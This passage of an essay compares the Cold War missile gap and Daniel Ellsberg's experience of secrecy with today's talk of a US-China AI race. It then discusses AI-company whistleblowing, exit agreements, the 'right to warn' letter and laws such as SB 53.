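In the article they then wrote for the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, the two men make a more careful claim. They grant that some sprints are justified and that some mistaken ones do little harm, and they ask policy makers to gather intelligence soberly before starting one. They also argue that mistakes are more likely with AI than with missiles, because software is hard to inspect. Missy Cummings, an AI expert, has argued that a country could fake an advance quite easily and lead its rivals to chase something that does not exist.

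In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, proposed a "Manhattan Project-like" programme to acquire AGI. In the discussion that followed, people on the Effective Altruism Forum linked to Belfield's post. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) do not think a race to AGI is under way. Their paper, *Against racing to AGI*, sets out the case for racing that they oppose, including the view of Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic that democracies should get to AGI before authoritarian states do.

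*Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) describes how a government could run such a project more safely. It says that wrong beliefs about German and Soviet progress made the atomic scientists less cautious. It proposes a separate office to track China's progress, with no ties to the teams building the AGI, so that nobody can exaggerate the threat to speed up their own work. This seems the right fix, because the Air Force had supplied RAND with both its estimates and its budget.

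### The sprint has already happened

Belfield put the cost of a hypothetical AGI sprint at about $84 billion a year, or 0.4 per cent of the American economy. In March 2026 Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* reported that Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta had together announced $650 billion in AI spending for the year. The economy has grown since Belfield wrote, so the same share would now be nearer $125 billion, about a fifth of what the four companies plan to spend.

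The comparison is imperfect because the money is private, is spent worldwide, and does not all go towards AGI. Still, Belfield pictured scientists persuading a government to sprint, and investors have funded something larger without a government. The companies are mostly competing with each other. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes an argument that the real race to AGI is between companies based mainly in the United States, and that many who talk of a Chinese threat stand to profit from it.

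### How far behind China is

During the missile gap, Americans feared a Soviet lead in long-range missiles when the Soviets had almost none, but China does have advanced AI. CAISI (2026), the US government's centre for testing AI, found that DeepSeek V4 Pro, the best Chinese model it had tested, was about eight months behind the leading American models. On the tests DeepSeek chose, the gap was about two months. CAISI is not a neutral party, but it chose its tests before seeing results and included some that no developer could have trained for.

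The two answers differ because the measured gap depends heavily on the test. On a set of hard science questions, DeepSeek's model scored 90 per cent and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 96. On an unpublished test of rewriting software in another programming language, they scored 44 and 78. Gaps measured in percentage points shrink as both sides approach full marks, so they can make the contest look closer than it is. That is a reason to be cautious about two reported figures. ChinaTechNews.com (2026), in *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%*, gives that figure for June and takes it from Bloomberg Intelligence. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (China Daily, 2026), an October report in a state newspaper, gives 3 per cent.

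Estimates in months agree more closely. The research group Epoch AI found that Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months from 2023 to the end of 2025, and never by less than four. Its *Open-weight models* put the best downloadable model, which is Chinese, six to seven months behind in hacking ability in October 2026. Rankings also change quickly. Kimi K3, from the Beijing company Moonshot, ranked third in the world in July and ninth by mid-September, according to ABC News' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026). It scored 32.2 per cent on a British and American test of hacking ability, against an average of 76.2 for top US models (Shen, *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, 2026). In late November, *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) put the possible lag at up to nine months, with US export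 controls among the causes.

So China is a close competitor, and the US no longer has the wide lead that was reassuring in 2022. But the evidence mostly supports Belfield's view that China is not racing to build AGI. The Wire China concluded in September 2025 that it did not appear to be. Gong Ke, a Chinese professor quoted in Geopolitechs' *A Davos Discussion on China's "AI+" Policy*, said that the government's national AI plan never mentions AGI and is about getting AI into everyday use. Brookings found Chinese firms less interested in AGI than American ones, although the heads of DeepSeek and Alibaba are exceptions.

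Belfield's list of warning signs gives a mixed result. Chinese researchers have not stopped sharing their work. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition* (2026) notes that Moonshot put Kimi K3 online for anyone to download within two weeks of its release. Spending by the smaller firms also gives little sign of a sprint. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that in 2025 Anthropic alone spent over ten times as much on computing as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. However, Reuters has reported that China told its AI leaders to avoid travelling to the United States, as a country might do before a sprint. A secret state project would be hard to detect from any of these signs.

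### Whether to call it a race

American officials have mostly stopped asking whether their opponent is racing. The White House called its 2025 AI plan "Winning the Race". Pete Hegseth, the defense secretary, has said that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", meaning AI that does not reliably do what people intend. *The AI Race Isn't Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026) collects such statements and argues against them. It says that a race needs a finish line and AI has none. The leader's discoveries also leak. OpenAI released its first reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before answering, in September 2024, and DeepSeek had one four months later. If that is typical, an American effort to move faster would speed up China as well, much as spies in the Manhattan Project sped up the Soviet bomb.

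The best argument on the other side is that self-improving AI could make a seven-month lead decisive, if the first country to automate AI research pulled steadily further ahead. ChinaTalk's *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement* says this idea is behind much of the race talk in San Francisco and Washington, and that China is not close to automating AI research. Arbel and Tokson expect shortages of chips and electricity to slow self-improvement. They may be right, but counting Chinese models cannot settle a disagreement about how AI progress works.

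Even a decisive lead is worth having only if the winner can control what it has built. Katja Grace, on the blog worldspiritsockpuppet, distinguishes the fact that people are racing from the claim that racing is in their interest. Grace compares AI developers to cities rushing to bring in wooden horses before their enemies do, without knowing whether the horses hold treasure or soldiers. This argument goes further than Belfield's, because it would make racing unwise even against an opponent who really was racing.

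Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, judge that China is not yet determined to race to superintelligence and fear that the United States could provoke it into doing so. The missile gap offers some support for that fear, because the Soviet Union began a large build-up about five years after the Americans began theirs.

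## Secrecy and the duty of insiders to speak

On 7 June 1961 American intelligence agencies reported internally that the missile gap did not exist, and the government classified their estimate above Top Secret. Many people whose work depended on the gap therefore lacked the clearance to learn that it was a mistake. Belfield argues in *Are you really in a race?* that this secrecy prolonged both the myth and the rush to build missiles.

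That secret can explain only part of the build-up, since Gilpatric gave his speech four months later. Secrecy probably did more harm in the 1950s. The Army and the Navy doubted the Air Force's missile figures, but their dissent was also classified, and the government sidelined it. Ellsberg later wrote that his clearances had been his "undoing". He and his colleagues believed in the missile gap because they had read secret estimates of it, and their years of work on this imaginary danger added to a real one.

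### The warning to Kissinger

Ellsberg thought secrecy also changed how people listen. He warned Henry Kissinger of this in late 1968, when Kissinger was about to enter government for the first time. Mother Jones' *Daniel Ellsberg on the Limits of Knowledge* (2010) reprints the warning from Ellsberg's memoir *Secrets*.

When Kissinger was about to receive fifteen or twenty clearances higher than Top Secret, Ellsberg told him that he would first be thrilled, and then feel like a fool for having written about foreign policy for years without the information they gave him. After about two weeks, Ellsberg said, he would get used to having it and start to think everyone else was a fool. He would need two or three years to learn that secret reports leave out a great deal and are often wrong.

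By then Kissinger would have stopped learning from outsiders, and Ellsberg warned that he risked becoming "something like a moron". Whenever an outsider gave him advice, he would wonder whether they would say the same if they knew what he knew. Ellsberg said this exercise is so tiring that people give it up and stop listening. Kissinger would also have to hide what he knew, so he would come to treat conversations with outsiders as a way to manage what they believed.

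This could happen even if every secret report were accurate, because the harm comes from ignoring people who know other things. The evidence is mostly Ellsberg's own experience, though he said he had also seen the effect in his superiors and colleagues. A reader of Belfield's post mentioned an unconfirmed theory that would fit Ellsberg's account: secrecy helps explain why intelligence analysts did poorly in forecasting tournaments.

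### Fear of exclusion

At RAND dinner parties, two or three men at a time gathered in a corner to share secrets in low voices. Their wives, who had no clearances, went to another room after the meal so that the men could talk. Ellsberg remembered the glamour of belonging to such a group. Anyone who lost a clearance lost their place in these groups as well as their career.

Index on Censorship's *Daniel Ellsberg* (2021) quotes Ellsberg as saying that people will go along with almost anything "rather than be expelled from a group that they value". He thought that most of a whistleblower's colleagues also know what is happening and agree that the public should hear of it, but don't ask whether they should be the one to tell.

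A promise of secrecy adds to the pressure to stay silent. Ellsberg told a story about Ingvar Bratt, who had exposed illegal sales by the Swedish arms company Bofors. When Bratt told his son, who was about ten, what Ellsberg had done, the boy said it was wrong because you should never break a promise. Ellsberg advised young people to cross their fingers when signing a secrecy agreement, since they cannot know what an employer will later ask them to hide.

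James C. Thomson Jr., an Asia specialist who had worked in the Johnson White House, wrote in *How Could Vietnam Happen?* (The Atlantic, April 1968) that the administration kept dissenters in line more gently, by making them feel at home. George Ball, the number two at the State Department, became the official devil's advocate on Vietnam, and his colleagues asked him from time to time to speak against the war. Ball presumably felt that he had fought for what was right, and his colleagues felt that they had listened, but the war continued to escalate. Thomson himself had enjoyed being called his boss's "favorite dove".

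Thomson also described an "effectiveness" trap, in which officials kept quiet on one issue to preserve their influence for the next, and did not resign for the same reason. He conceded that Ball's objections may have slowed the war.

### What a former OpenAI employee recognised

Someone posted the Kissinger warning on an online forum, and someone else added Thomson's passages. A former OpenAI employee replied that this was happening at OpenAI and probably at other companies trying to build AGI. When asked, the former employee clarified that they meant Thomson's passage on the taming of dissent. The effect Ellsberg described to Kissinger might follow as secrecy increased.

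The former employee had experienced one effect and only expected the other. Colleagues would have called the former employee outspoken, but this person had often held back things that seemed true and important, for fear of causing trouble or losing credibility. After talking with others, the former employee had the impression that many felt the pressure more strongly. Critics voiced polite versions of their criticisms, the others listened patiently and found a reason to carry on, and both sides felt good about it. The former employee could not say how large the effect was, but suggested regular anonymous surveys as a possible remedy.

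Another participant complained that Thomson never quite explains what goes wrong, because welcoming people who disagree to meetings sounds healthy. A third suggested that warnings weaken as people pass them on. An expert who believes that something will probably kill everyone calls it "a huge problem" to avoid sounding mad. The listener allows for the expert's enthusiasm and reports only "a problem", and the next person hears that the plan needs a better justification. This explanation is plausible, and if it is right, a written estimate is more valuable than a meeting because a number is harder to soften.

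### Staying to improve the plan

Ellsberg's war plan is the best argument for insiders to stay in their jobs. It cut the estimated deaths in a nuclear war from 600 million to 100 million. If there was a 10 per cent chance of such a war while the plan was in force, it saved an expected 50 million lives, more than almost any leak could.

Ellsberg nevertheless came to see his part in nuclear war planning as shameful. His son Michael told Shapira that Ellsberg considered a system aimed at hundreds of millions of civilians evil, and that making it somewhat less deadly did not excuse taking part. A more practical reason is that the change may not have saved the 500 million lives, because smoke from the burning cities could have caused a nuclear winter that starved nearly everyone under either plan.

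In a 2013 lecture reported by MIT News, Ellsberg said his greatest regret concerned Vietnam. He started work at the Pentagon in August 1964, as reports came in of a North Vietnamese attack on American ships in the Gulf of Tonkin. By Michael's account, Ellsberg and others there knew within days that the government's public statements about it were false. Ellsberg also knew that President Johnson, then campaigning for election, was planning a wider war. He said he did not believe there would have been a Vietnam War if he had released the documents that year.

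The Pentagon Papers did not stop the war when they came out in 1971. Michael says they helped to shorten it, mainly because Nixon's reaction to them fed into the Watergate scandal. The papers only went up to 1968, and Ellsberg had expected Nixon to dismiss them as old history. Documents about a sitting president's plans, published before an election, might have done much more. An insider who waits for certainty may find that the information has lost most of its value.

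Quiet departures have done little to stop nuclear weapons programmes. Rotblat left the Manhattan Project without giving his reasons, and the project continued. Belfield mentions that, as far as Ellsberg knew, the only person to leave the hydrogen bomb programme over its purpose was Ellsberg's father, a factory designer, who also kept his reason secret.

### Michael Ellsberg's rule

Michael Ellsberg says that people at AI companies owe the public a warning if internal estimates show the danger to be much greater than their leaders admit. He is sure that his father, Daniel, would have agreed, even though Daniel had no view on whether AI will cause a catastrophe. The duty arises from a gap between what a company knows and what it tells people, so it does not require a view on that question.

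Michael adds a second rule, which he presents as more his own. He says that anyone who thinks they are building something with even a 10 per cent chance of ending humanity should stop, take a pay cut if necessary, and speak out, even if their company has been perfectly honest. He accepts that the company will replace whoever leaves, but thinks the public is more likely to believe people who have given up millions of dollars than to believe campaigners.

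The first rule is hard to apply to estimates of risk. Ellsberg had a graph from the Joint Chiefs, but a figure for the chance that AI escapes control is a judgment, and two colleagues can honestly differ by a factor of ten. If one of them leaks the higher number, the public learns of a disagreement and may take it for a cover-up. The rule works much better for test results, because an employee can show that a model failed a safety test the company said it had passed.

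People who stay can reply that someone has to run those tests, and that if the worried staff leave, less worried people will do it. This argument is serious, but Thomson heard the same one in Washington, and it needs evidence that staying changes anything. Shapira recalls an Anthropic employee who was glad the company was at the forefront because its chief executive, Dario Amodei, would "do something" when AI became superintelligent, though the employee did not know what.

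Before he left OpenAI, Daniel Kokotajlo tried to persuade the company to change. He told its chief executive, Sam Altman, that it should "pivot to safety", and by his account Altman agreed but little changed, according to a New York Times report quoted in *OpenAI #8*, a 2024 newsletter by Zvi Mowshowitz. Kokotajlo's account is very close to what Thomson said happened to Ball.

### From exit agreements to a "right to warn"

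When Kokotajlo resigned in April 2024, OpenAI asked him to sign a promise never to criticise the company. If he refused, he would lose his vested equity, the share in the company he had already earned, within 60 days. TIME's *Daniel Kokotajlo* values that equity at about $2 million. He and his wife decided that his freedom to speak was worth more, and he did not sign.

The terms became public in May. OpenAI apologised and promised not to enforce them, and Shapira says it later restored the equity. Anthropic had also used such agreements and kept some of them confidential. In a statement quoted in *Habryka's Shortform Feed*, Anthropic told people who had signed one that they were now free to say so.

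On 4 June 2024 thirteen current and former employees published an open letter calling for a "right to warn" about AI. Eleven had worked at OpenAI and two at Google DeepMind. All four who were still at OpenAI signed anonymously. They asked companies to make four promises:

- not to forbid criticism about risks, or punish it by taking away equity
- to set up an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent expert body
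- to let staff raise concerns in public, as long as they protect trade secrets
- not to punish staff who publish confidential information about risks after other channels have failed

Ellsberg would have recognised the last of these, since he went to Congress before the newspapers. It was also the most disputed. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI called it "obviously crazy" because it would let safety staff release confidential material on their own judgment, which could be dangerous. He said staff already talked about the risk of catastrophe all the time, with their leaders' support, and that leaks would destroy the trust that made this possible. Mowshowitz doubted that OpenAI's staff were as free as Achiam said, but also thought the fourth promise asked a lot. He preferred a duty to warn, under which people break the rules only in an extreme case and accept the consequences.

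Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* criticized the signatories for accusing OpenAI of recklessness but giving few details. Ellsberg, by contrast, had released 7,000 pages. But the signatories were asking for permission to speak, and one of them, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, said he had nothing in particular to warn about.

The internal channel they wanted can also fail. Leopold Aschenbrenner says he wrote a memo warning that OpenAI was poorly protected against spies, and shared it with the board after a serious security incident. OpenAI later fired him and gave leaking as the main reason. He says the company told him that he would only have been warned if he hadn't written the memo. OpenAI had not responded to his account when Mowshowitz wrote about it.

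### What the law protects

Ordinary American whistleblower law mostly protects people who report crimes, but building a dangerous AI is often legal. Bullock and Arnold (2025), in *Protecting AI Whistleblowers*, give the example of a company whose new model can carry out devastating cyberattacks. The company adds safeguards that its own staff think are easy to bypass, misdescribes its test results in public, and releases the model. An employee who reported this to the government might have no protection, because it is unclear whether the company broke any law.

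The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in 2025 with bipartisan support, would protect employees who report a "substantial and specific" danger to public safety, public health or national security, even when nobody has broken a law. It would also void any contract in which an employee gives up this protection. In June 2025, Bullock and Arnold thought the bill had as good a chance as any AI bill so far, but they did not predict that it would pass.

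California moved faster, enacting SB 53 in September 2025. The law, which took effect in January 2026, bars developers of the most advanced models from punishing staff who report a catastrophic risk to the authorities or to certain people inside the company. However, its new protections for such reports cover only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious safety incidents, so an engineer who came across the same problem by chance might not qualify.

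Neither law would protect someone who did what Ellsberg did. Both protect reports to officials or within the company, and Bullock and Arnold note that the federal bill would probably not cover disclosures to the press or warnings about very speculative dangers. These limits are a reasonable way to protect trade secrets, but they could also exclude warnings about AI risk, which is speculative until it happens.

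Ellsberg's influence on this campaign is easy to overstate. The open letter does not mention him, and neither do Bullock and Arnold. They model their case on finance, where the Securities and Exchange Commission has paid more than $2.2 billion to 444 whistleblowers since 2012. The people who invoke him are mostly his son and participants in online discussions of AI risk.

### Where the comparison strains

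Officials in the 1960s said publicly that the Vietnam War was going well and privately that it was not, but the leaders of AI companies often warn of the danger in public. In September 2026, for example, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI wrote that no company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer (Axios, *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, 2026). A leaked memo making the same point would add little to what is already public. Michael's first rule therefore applies less to AI companies than it would have to the Pentagon, and the argument depends more on his second rule.

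But a company can make a general admission and still keep a specific secret. In *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*, Kokotajlo guesses that companies typically have a new capability for three to nine months before they announce it. He expects the first AGI to stay secret for some months, known only to the leadership, the security staff and a few teams. If he is right, those people will be in much the same position as Kissinger in 1969. They will know something enormous that outside experts don't, which will give them a ready excuse to ignore those experts.

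The penalties also differ greatly. Ellsberg faced 115 years in prison, while Kokotajlo risked losing about $2 million. But OpenAI's agreement was broader than the Espionage Act in one respect, since it forbade criticism based on facts that were already public. *simeon c's shortform* suggests that donors repay some of what Kokotajlo gave up, to encourage others. Donors could not undo a prison sentence, which people working on AGI could face if the government took over its development, as some government advisers have proposed.

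Some secrets are worth keeping, such as the weights of a dangerous model, the numbers that make it work. Publishing them would give everyone the model, and Aschenbrenner complained that OpenAI guarded such things too loosely. Ellsberg told Index on Censorship that there were secrets he would not release, and that he did not fully share Julian Assange's belief in almost complete openness for governments. An AI company can usually publish how likely it thinks a disaster is without explaining how to cause one, so most of what Michael wants disclosed would be safe to disclose.

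SB 53 requires the largest AI developers to publish their safety rules and to summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk when they release a new model. The nuclear war planners of 1961 published nothing comparable. The companies' reports are useful, but the companies write them, and outsiders can rarely check them against the full test results. Employees can compare the published version with the internal one, which makes an insider's job clearer.
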